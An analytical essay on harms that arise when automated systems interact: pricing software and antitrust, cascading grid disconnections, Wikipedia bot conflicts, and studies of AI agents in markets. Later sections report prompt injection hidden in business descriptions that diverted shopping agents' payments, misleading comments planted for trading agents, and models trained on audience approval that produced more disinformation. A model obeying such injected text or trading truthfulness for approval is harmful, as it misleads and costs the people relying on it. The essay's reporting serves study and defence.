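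Lawyers describe an arrangement through a common supplier as a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and an agreement among those customers is the rim. If competing customers have agreed through the supplier to fix prices, the arrangement is illegal regardless of its effects. Buying the same product does not by itself amount to an agreement among the customers.

Courts have begun to apply this test to pricing software. Two federal appeals courts have reached different results in cases about hotels that used products from the same vendor, Cendyn. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed a similar case against Atlantic City casino hotels to go ahead. The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let such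 a claim proceed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

In the Third Circuit case *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), hotel guests allege that each hotel continuously sent its confidential prices and occupancy to Cendyn's Rainmaker software, which combined them with competitors' data and recommended room rates. They allege that the hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time and that staff needed special permission to override them. They also allege that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

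The hotels did not cut prices to fill empty rooms, even though casino hotels also earn money when their guests gamble, and the judges could think of no explanation except collusion. That seems too strong, because American consumer prices in general rose by about 14% over the same three years, and a hotel may sensibly accept some empty rooms in return for higher rates. But the judges were deciding only whether the allegations, if true, made an agreement plausible, and the guests still have to prove them.

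The hotels' supporters asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same formula in a spreadsheet. The judges answered that the guests were alleging much more than that. The guests alleged that the software pooled competitors' confidential data and that each hotel could be confident the others would not undercut it. The judges also quoted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing strategies from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either.

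*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) identifies a possible conflict between the two appeals courts that could lead the Supreme Court to take up the question. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* emphasizes the allegation of pooled data. If that allegation distinguishes the cases, the rulings may be compatible. Both would let a seller use the same software as its rivals, as long as it made its own pricing decisions and the software did not pool their confidential data.

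### State and European rules

California and New York both passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. California's AB 325 applies to any industry and covers pricing methods that two or more parties use and that rely on competitors' data, public or confidential. It bans using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it separately bans coercing anyone to adopt the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff does not have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

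New York's law is narrower because it applies only to rented homes, but stricter because it targets the software's function directly. As enacted, it bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that gathers rental data from several owners and processes them to suggest terms. The restriction isn't limited to confidential data, so a product that would satisfy RealPage's federal settlement could still be unlawful in New York.

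In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements between firms and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. In the 2016 Eturas case, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a limit on discounts in an online booking system that many travel agencies used. Agencies that knew about the limit could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. As in America, the shared system mattered because it could connect competitors who had never spoken to one another.

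None of this generally applies to independent adaptation. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm's own decision to adopt pricing software would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if tacit collusion followed. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), MacKay and Weinstein identify a further gap, because the harm that arises when firms price at different speeds does not require even tacit coordination. In the example above, B's program and A's decision to charge 1.64 would both be lawful.

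This limit is reasonable because firms that respond to a rival's prices are often competing, and a ban on matching price cuts would keep some prices high. Judges have also had no way to inspect the pricing rule a human manager follows, so they have looked for messages and meetings instead. Clark and Ershov point out that a program's rule is written in its code, where an authority could examine it. Some economists want the law to prohibit particular pricing rules.

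Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested other changes in 2018, to be considered if evidence of harm grew. Firms that broke competition law might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed, and the algorithms' suppliers might also become liable. Both proposals would apply only after an infringement, so they would not help customers of two petrol stations whose separate programs had each learned to respond to price cuts.

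## Power equipment that met its standards and disconnected together

A seller can start using a pricing program without anyone's approval, but power equipment has to meet technical standards before it connects to a grid, and many devices also need a certificate from a testing laboratory. Even so, large amounts of equipment have repeatedly disconnected after a brief fault, and in April 2025 a series of disconnections left Spain and Portugal without power. Some of the equipment had met its requirements and some had not.

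### Frequency, voltage and inverters

A grid has to keep frequency and voltage close to fixed values. Frequency is 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. It falls when customers use more power than generators supply, and rises when they use less. Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. As Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

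Solar panels produce direct current, which a programmable electronic device called an inverter converts into the alternating current of the grid. Most wind turbines also connect through inverters. Grid equipment disconnects automatically when voltage or frequency leaves a permitted range, because abnormal values can damage it. Small generators on local networks had another reason to disconnect, since they could otherwise keep wires live in an area cut off from the main grid.

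### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California reached an important group of transmission lines. At 11:45 a.m. it caused a short circuit between two conductors of a 500-kilovolt (kV) line. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as intended. The fault did not cut off any solar plants, but plants across the region reduced their output by 1,178 megawatts (MW), according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grids. Its *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) records that the event involved 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers.

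About 700 MW of the loss came from a measurement error. The fault distorted the voltage wave, and some inverters, which estimated frequency almost instantly, calculated a value below 57 Hz. Their settings made them disconnect within 10 milliseconds at that level. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

About 450 MW more was lost when inverters stayed connected but stopped supplying current because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal. NERC calls this "momentary cessation", although output took about two minutes to recover. Inverters supplying roughly another 100 MW shut down because of excessive internal current, which the manufacturers could not yet explain.

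Frequency returned to normal in about seven minutes. But the local utility and California's grid operator searched their records and found ten more losses of this kind by May 2017, ranging from 30 to 579 MW.

### What the standards said

NERC's standard for large plants, PRC-024-2, listed how long a plant had to stay connected at each frequency. For the western grid, the entry for 57 Hz and below was "instantaneous trip". Many manufacturers took this to mean that an inverter must disconnect at once. NERC's investigators recommended clarifying that a plant *may* disconnect at those frequencies if it needs to protect its equipment.

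A second standard, IEEE 1547, covered generators under 10 MW on local networks and put more emphasis on disconnecting. Solar developers had to buy inverters certified to UL 1741, whose safety tests drew on IEEE 1547. As a result, large solar plants used certified inverters whose behaviour conflicted with the standard for the high-voltage grid. Some connection agreements also explicitly allowed inverters to stop supplying current during a fault.

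The frequency error was a defect in the device. Manufacturers later played recordings of the fault into their inverters, and one model again calculated a frequency far below the actual value. A manufacturer could have run such a test beforehand without knowing anything about other plants, because faults on power lines are routine.

The inverters behind the 450 MW are a better example of acceptable devices causing trouble together. They measured the low voltage correctly and responded in a way that their manufacturers considered permissible and some connection agreements allowed. One plant doing this would hardly affect the grid, but many did it at the same moment. Their behaviour was correlated because they were responding to the same fault, not to one another.

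### Rising voltage in Spain

In Spain on 28 April 2025, power plants also responded to the effects of other plants disconnecting. About 55 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to several interacting factors and does not assign legal responsibility.

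Just after noon, voltage and power flows in Iberia began to swing back and forth. Bialek writes that the controls of one renewable plant caused the first oscillation, which lasted about five minutes. The second began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes. It was a well-known pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe.

Operators reconnected ten transmission lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage.

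A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. If the current falls by 20%, the line absorbs 36% less reactive power but produces about as much as before, so the voltage rises. Cutting exports and spreading the same power over ten more lines both reduced the current in Spain's lines.

By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and voltages were within their limits. Then plants began to reduce output or disconnect.

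| Time | Event | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units disconnect or reduce output | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |

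Each loss raised the voltage in two ways. The lines carried less power, so they absorbed less reactive power. The plants had also been absorbing reactive power, and they stopped when they disconnected.

Even a plant that only reduced its output pushed the voltage up. Spain's renewable plants kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to output, so a plant that absorbed 10 units at full output absorbed 5 at half output, even if the voltage was already too high. The higher voltage caused more plants to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. Each of the last three groups in the table was larger than the one before.

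After 12:33:18 voltage rose sharply in southern Spain and then in Portugal, and many more generators disconnected. Frequency fell, so an automatic system began cutting off customers to bring demand down to the reduced supply. The system worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers raised the voltage further, because it reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. Bialek notes that blocking the system would not have prevented the blackout. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24, less than a minute and a half after the first losses.

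### Which plants had complied

The renewable plants that kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to output were following Spanish rules. Those rules were the problem because they took no account of the voltage around each plant. In Portugal, renewable plants above 1 MW help control voltage, and none disconnected until the voltage surge from Spain arrived.

Conventional power stations were supposed to respond to voltage, and some did so poorly. They were required to meet their target for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that several large generators did not. ENTSO-E says some may have had exemptions. Spain did not penalise generators that fell short, and its rules did not specify how generators should respond to rapid changes.

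Generators had to stay connected until the voltage on the 400 kV network reached 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. Yet Bialek reports that transmission voltages in Spain stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, by which time about 2,000 MW had disconnected in 21 seconds. The panel found that some generators were set to disconnect at voltages below the required limits. Some plants also disconnected instantly, without a delay that would have let a brief voltage spike pass.

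It is not clear how much of the loss came from plants that broke the rules. ENTSO-E reports that many settings "diverged from applicable requirements or were not aligned with system needs", which groups violations with settings that were lawful but poor. The panel also could not establish why most of the last 928 MW disconnected.

The companies involved emphasise different causes. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, called for a review of protection settings to prevent "incorrect disconnections". EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, stresses persistent problems with voltage control across the Spanish grid. It notes that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025.

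EPRI also notes that many renewable plants connect through substations owned by third parties. Rapid changes on the 400 kV side of these substations caused excessive voltage on the 220 kV side, and the substations disconnected. A plant could therefore lose its connection even if its own settings were correct. Spain's competition and energy regulator opened investigations of Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies in April 2026 but had not announced results by August.

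The blackout was partly an interaction harm. A plant that disconnected below the required voltage was faulty by itself, and an inspector could have found the fault by comparing the plant's setting with the rule. But even correct settings would have left little room for error, because Spain allowed the network to reach 435 kV, the same voltage at which some plants could disconnect. The fixed proportion of reactive power strengthened the feedback loop even where plants obeyed the rules. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that more spare capacity to control reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

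### Data centres that switched to backup power

Large customers can also disconnect together. Data centres protect their computers by switching to batteries or generators when the grid's voltage dips. On 10 July 2024 about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid in Virginia after equipment failed on a 230 kV line. NERC's *Incident Review* found that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of it.

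The line's controls tried to restore power three times from each end, in case the fault was temporary. It was permanent, so voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Many data centres had a system that counted dips and typically switched the site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stayed on backup until staff reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours.

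Raising the count from three to four would not have helped, because the fourth dip came only 21 seconds after the first. A count of five would have avoided the problem, because no more than four dips fell within any one minute. A data-centre designer could work this out only by knowing how the line's controls behaved.

Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that "no individual setting was wrong" and that the two protective systems had never been coordinated. This is mostly fair, since each system worked sensibly on its own. But utilities routinely make repeated attempts to restore a line, so a designer could have tested the counter against a typical sequence. Savalia also wants utilities to publish the sequences they use.

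A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of load disconnected in the same part of Virginia. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that a first wave of 2,970 MW raised the voltage and that a second wave of 1,099 MW disconnected in response. If so, some data centres disconnected because others had, much as the Spanish plants did. However, the preliminary timeline in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) shows that the last failed attempt to restore the line came ten seconds before the second wave, so another voltage dip may have contributed.

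### Device limits based on the whole grid

After the Blue Cut fire, the manufacturer whose inverters had miscalculated the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency. Both delays are far longer than the distortion from a normal fault lasts.

How quickly inverters should recover from a voltage dip depends on how many stop at once, so engineers could not determine it by testing one inverter. NERC's task force therefore simulated the western grid on a day of record solar output. In the simulation, a fault at one major substation pulled the voltage below 90% of normal at plants producing about 7,200 MW. Frequency fell to about 59.37 Hz, low enough to trigger automatic power cuts, when all of these plants disconnected, but there were no cuts when they returned at 10% of their output per second.

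NERC recommended that inverters return to full output within five seconds, which left some margin. A tester can check a single inverter against this limit, even though it came from a study of the whole grid and depends on that study's assumptions. In the local utility's own simulation, 5,563 MW disconnected and frequency fell only to 59.62 Hz, which would not have triggered power cuts.

The investigators also recommended reviewing whether inverters should ever be allowed to stop supplying current within the range where plants had to stay connected. That would be harder to achieve with existing equipment. At least one manufacturer said about 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement.

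NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes a similar loss during another California fire in October 2017, and NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) describes two more. In a podcast, the Western Power Pool discusses a fifth event, in which the grid lost about 1,000 MW of solar output after a fault that protective equipment had cleared quickly. A limit based on simulations accounts only for what engineers include in them. NERC assumed in its simulations that manufacturers had fixed the frequency error, and it did not model the controls of small solar systems on local networks. In Spain, rooftop systems added to the rise in voltage when they shut down.

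Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025 and adopted further rules in 2026. ENTSO-E's panel also recommended automatic switching of reactors, a lower maximum operating voltage of 420 kV, and checks of protection settings. It asked grid operators to investigate unexpected disconnections during normal operation too, because they can reveal a bad setting before a crisis. These recommendations are voluntary.

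Rules for data centres are at an earlier stage. Texas has required large electronic loads to stay connected through specified voltage dips since August 2026. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC, which it oversees, to submit the first mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads by 31 December. Wharton expects the standards to require data for modelling how such sites disconnect and recover. Minimum requirements for staying connected will probably follow in 2027.

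## Recommenders, content generators and shopping agents

Programs that edit Wikipedia, called bots, need approval before they can run. On the English edition, volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group have reviewed proposed bots since 2004. The group approves each bot for one specific task. Many approved bots work on the same articles, so one bot's edit becomes another's input.

### Wikipedia's bots

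Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, looked for conflict among bots in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, which are edits that undo a change by restoring an earlier version of the article. Over the decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, compared with 3 times for the average human. The bot average was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years.

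These averages are high partly because bots make so many edits. Reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans', and the gap between Portuguese and German disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much the bots edited.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) studied 561,936 reverts of one bot by another in seven languages. In 94% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on the same article. About 96% of the reverts came from routine maintenance of links.

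For example, editors renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States several times because they disagreed about the spacing around a dash. After one change, the bot Xqbot updated an old page that redirected readers to the article. Seven months later an editor restored the earlier title, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. That edit returned the page to its previous text, so it counted as a revert, although both bots were running the same code and had done their job correctly.

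Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts were real conflicts, and at most 4%. The lower figure excludes reverts made more than 180 days after the original edit, so it would miss a very slow conflict. Both researchers had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but they published their data and code for others to check. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves traced most of the reverts to links between languages, and they believed the conflict ended in 2013, when a central database took over those links.

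One of the real conflicts involved Mathbot, which kept lists of mathematical articles, and FrescoBot, which tidied links. Mathbot wrote each link with the article's title twice, once as the destination and once as the display text. FrescoBot removed the duplicate every month or two, and Mathbot restored it in its next daily update. The bots reverted each other's edits 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed.

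Either bot would have passed a test on a copy of the lists, because it would have finished its task and found nothing to change on a second run. Mathbot's duplicate titles were a minor fault under Wikipedia's conventions, but hardly a reason to reject the bot. The harm was small because readers saw the same links throughout.

A conflict in July 2016 had a simpler cause. CyberBot II was meant to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the references and CyberBot II broke them again, resulting in 396 reverts on 15 pages. The defect was in CyberBot II alone, which would have damaged those references even if no other bot had been running.

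### Programs that learn what an audience likes

On a social network, a recommender ranks posts partly by how people reacted to earlier ones. If software writes the posts and learns from which ones do well, the two systems form a feedback loop. This loop could come to favour false or inflammatory posts even if neither system's owner wanted them.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the writer's half of this loop. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social-media posts about news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 different people, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou trained each model on the versions most of the audience preferred. In the method shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

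They then compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Harm measured | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
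| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

*Moloch's Bargain* reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these results come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

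Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, so the overall pattern is fairly convincing. The evidence that the harmful content persuaded the audience is weaker. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40% while its sales success barely changed, so some of the increase may be a side effect of the training.

El and Zou also asked real people to compare sales pitches from the original and trained versions of Llama. The participants preferred the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This supports using a simulated audience for sales, though people may judge news posts differently.

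The experiment had no recommender, and the audience did not learn. A writer can evidently become less truthful by adapting to a fixed audience, but the effect of a recommender that adapts to the writer is unknown. Retesting Qwen on its own after this training would have been enough to detect the rise in disinformation, though testing it only beforehand would not.

### AI-generated music on Deezer

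Deezer, a music-streaming service that recommends tracks to its users, says it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks attract only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the same share is fraudulent now, genuine listening to AI-generated tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

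Fraudsters upload tracks and generate fake plays to collect royalties. Several automated systems may take part, but the fraudster intends the result, and the scheme can work without the recommender. It would become an interaction harm only if the recommender counted the fake plays as a sign of popularity and suggested the track to real listeners. Their plays would then make the track look even more popular.

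To prevent this, Deezer removed more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. In July 2026 it also began deleting AI-generated tracks that had fake plays or that nobody had heard for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Deezer's figures therefore cannot show how far a recommender would promote such tracks without these measures.

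*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) provides limited evidence about other services. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026 already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists. A recommender may have suggested these tracks, but listeners could also have found them through a search or a friend.

Detection errors could also matter. If a detector wrongly flagged one human-made track in a thousand, about 39% of people with 500 human-made tracks would appear to have at least one AI-generated track. Deezer also sells its detector, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem.

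### Why outsiders know so little about recommenders

There is very little evidence of interaction harms from deployed recommenders. To measure how a recommender and content generators respond to each other, a researcher would need to know what the recommender showed each user, which items software made, and how both systems changed over time. The best test would stop one system from learning for a random group of users while the other continued to adapt. Only the platform can run this experiment on its recommender, and even it may not know how outside content generators are learning.

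Platforms generally keep these records and their ranking code private. Some of their reasons are good, since viewing histories are personal and spammers could more easily exploit a published ranking rule. But secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. Geiger and Halfaker could reinterpret the Wikipedia reverts because the edits, the bots' explanations and the approval discussions were public. An outsider who saw false posts spreading on a social network could not check in the same way whether the recommender was responsible.

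### Platforms, sellers and shopping agents

Shopping agents, AI agents that choose products for customers, add another automated system to online marketplaces. The platform ranks the products, and sellers write the descriptions and pay for prominence. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated such a market with six sellers whose prices were fixed, so the sellers could not tacitly collude to raise them.

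The best product had a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst had a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. A customer's benefit is quality minus price, which is 0.41 for the best product and −0.12 for the worst. The platform ranked products by this score:

(1 − w) × quality + w × (bid / 2)

Sellers could bid 0, 1 or 2 for prominence, and the platform chose the weight w, from 0 to 1. The platform earned money only if the winning seller had bid. It could also award a badge to one product. Sellers also chose how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to AI readers.

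The platform and sellers used Q-learning. The shopping agent was a fixed formula, not a language model. It favoured products that were near the top of the list or had a badge or tailored descriptions. Affonso ran each version of the market 100 times, for 20,000 rounds each.

| Who learns | Customers' average benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with ranking by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
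| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Customers lost 37.1% when both sides learned, compared with the 17.4% expected from adding the separate effects. Affonso attributes the extra 19.7 percentage points to the combination. When the platform ranks by quality, better sellers earn more per sale and can afford more tailoring, so the agent picks good products more often. When position depends on bids, sellers of poor products can buy the positions that the agent is most likely to choose. Neither side needs to know about the agent's biases or observe the other's strategy.

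Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", an odd name because the sellers' profits fell by 21.5%. The platform gained much less than customers and sellers lost.

The figure of 19.7 points is also doubtful. In the platform-only runs, sellers never bid, so the platform earned nothing from any ranking and could not learn which one earned the most. The 27% loss must have come from arbitrary choices. If the platform had kept the original arrangement, the separate effects would have been a 9.6% gain for customers, and the combination would account for 46.7 points. The total loss of 37.1% does not depend on this comparison.

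The result does not depend on Q-learning either. The combination still added 12.5 points with Exp3, the method that made Q-learning unattractive in den Boer's pricing simulations.

### How each part could pass its test

All three parts of Affonso's market could pass reasonable tests. A seller's software would seem to help customers if it were tested on a platform that ranks by quality. The platform's ranking rule would list products in order of quality for any w below 1 if the test sellers did not bid. Given a list in that order, with a badge on the best product, the shopping agent would choose that product about 61% of the time under the formula.

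The shopping agent is still flawed on its own. A tester could find its biases by shuffling the list and moving the badge, without knowing anything about the platform or the sellers. When Affonso removed these biases, the extra harm from the combination fell from 19.7 points to 0.7.

But customers would be worse off with that unbiased agent. The formula gives so little weight to quality and price that, without the biases, the agent chooses almost at random. Customers' average benefit would be about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they received when the platform and sellers both exploited the biased agent. A useful shopping agent would have to ignore position and also give much more weight to quality and price.

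Affonso also overstates the benefit of removing position bias, estimating that it would eliminate nearly 80% of the harm. In the run with every other bias present, customers still lost 13.6%, so removing position bias eliminated about 63% of the harm.

It is unclear how strongly real agents favour the top of a list. Affonso relied on *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar patterns. But *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments at Microsoft, found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, whatever their order. Since these two models behaved differently in the two studies, the bias probably depends a good deal on the task.

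### Agents on both sides of a sale

In Microsoft's simulated market, language models represented both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with those businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase satisfied the customer only if it included every item and feature they requested, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

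When the customer's agent received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary text search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. All these models now have successors.

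This may be partly because the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. A longer list includes more unsuitable businesses, and one of them may answer first. Showing customers more businesses would count as an improvement in a test of the search alone, and a test of the customer's agent with three good matches would reveal few problems.

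Bansal and colleagues conclude that parts that seem to work well in isolation can produce unintended results together, and they recommend simulating the whole market. Their evidence fits this conclusion, but a tester could find the agents' tendency to take the first offer, which is a weakness, by sending a single agent a poor offer and then a better one.

Some businesses in the experiments used fake credentials or hid instructions for the customer's agent in their descriptions. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. These were deliberate attacks on a weak component, and a tester could run them against one agent at a time.

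The preference for first offers could do more harm in a market where businesses learn from past sales, because they might invest in answering quickly instead of improving quality or lowering prices. The agents in Microsoft's market did not learn this way, so the experiments could not test this.

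## AI agents that trade or work alongside one another

During the 2010 crash, many firms' systems stopped trading at the same moment because each firm had set a limit on price movements. Language models might act in unison without such a rule. Developers train them on overlapping data, so agents that work for different owners may respond to the same news by placing the same order. Researchers have looked for this correlated behaviour in simulated markets. They have also given groups of agents shared software to work on, where the agents can interfere directly with one another's work.

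### Whether better models trade more alike

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI how they would trade a share in 64 situations. The situations differed in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views, and the gap between the share's price and its true value. None of the models was its maker's strongest.

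For each model, the researchers estimated how its orders changed with the gap. They treated the remainder, the part of each order that the gap did not explain, as the model's response to everything else. They compared these remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, and it made no clear difference whether both models came from the same company.

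This matters because traders' individual quirks normally cancel out. If the remainders of N traders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Adding traders shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by N. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρ × σ² was 0.010. The variance would be about 0.0002 for 100 independent traders, but about 0.0101 for 100 traders as similar as these models.

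The evidence that capability causes the similarity is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs. The paper's two measures of capability also rank OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano very differently. It is second from bottom among eight models on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but third from top in a ranking based on users' preferences.

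The remainders are not necessarily mistakes. Reacting to an analyst's view can be sensible. Better models may also resemble one another simply because they are more consistent, since a weak model that answers erratically will not resemble any other model.

### True and false news

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share, in which copies of one model traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 two-thirds of the way through. The agents saw a noisy estimate of this value.

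The price followed the true value more closely when the market contained more AI agents. When all the traders were AI agents, the average error was 1.33 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but had the largest error because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap between price and value.

The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's information in each round. All eight claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. For example, if the estimate is 120 and the price is 100, an agent that cuts the estimate by 25% values the share at 90 and sells when it should buy.

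With these comments, adding AI agents made prices less accurate. When all the traders were AI agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Ross and colleagues conclude that the agents' similarity, which had helped when their information was accurate, had become a danger.

However, the agents were already unreliable individually. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did. A tester could have found this weakness by showing the false comments to one agent.

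The agents' similarity probably made the damage worse, because a single misled trader in a large market would hardly move the price. But the experiment cannot show by how much, since every agent received the same false claims. A fairer comparison would give each agent a different rumour, so that some overvalued the share and others undervalued it.

### Copying other traders

Hansen and Lee (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They studied herding, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the crowd. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models in their place, all now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

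In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each trader can see the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A dealer adjusts the price after each trade. In one version the dealer knows that the traders have news about the asset. In the other the dealer is unsure, so the price moves less and copying earlier traders can be profitable.

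| | Professionals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer knows there is news: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Dealer knows there is news: made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Dealer unsure: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Dealer unsure: made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

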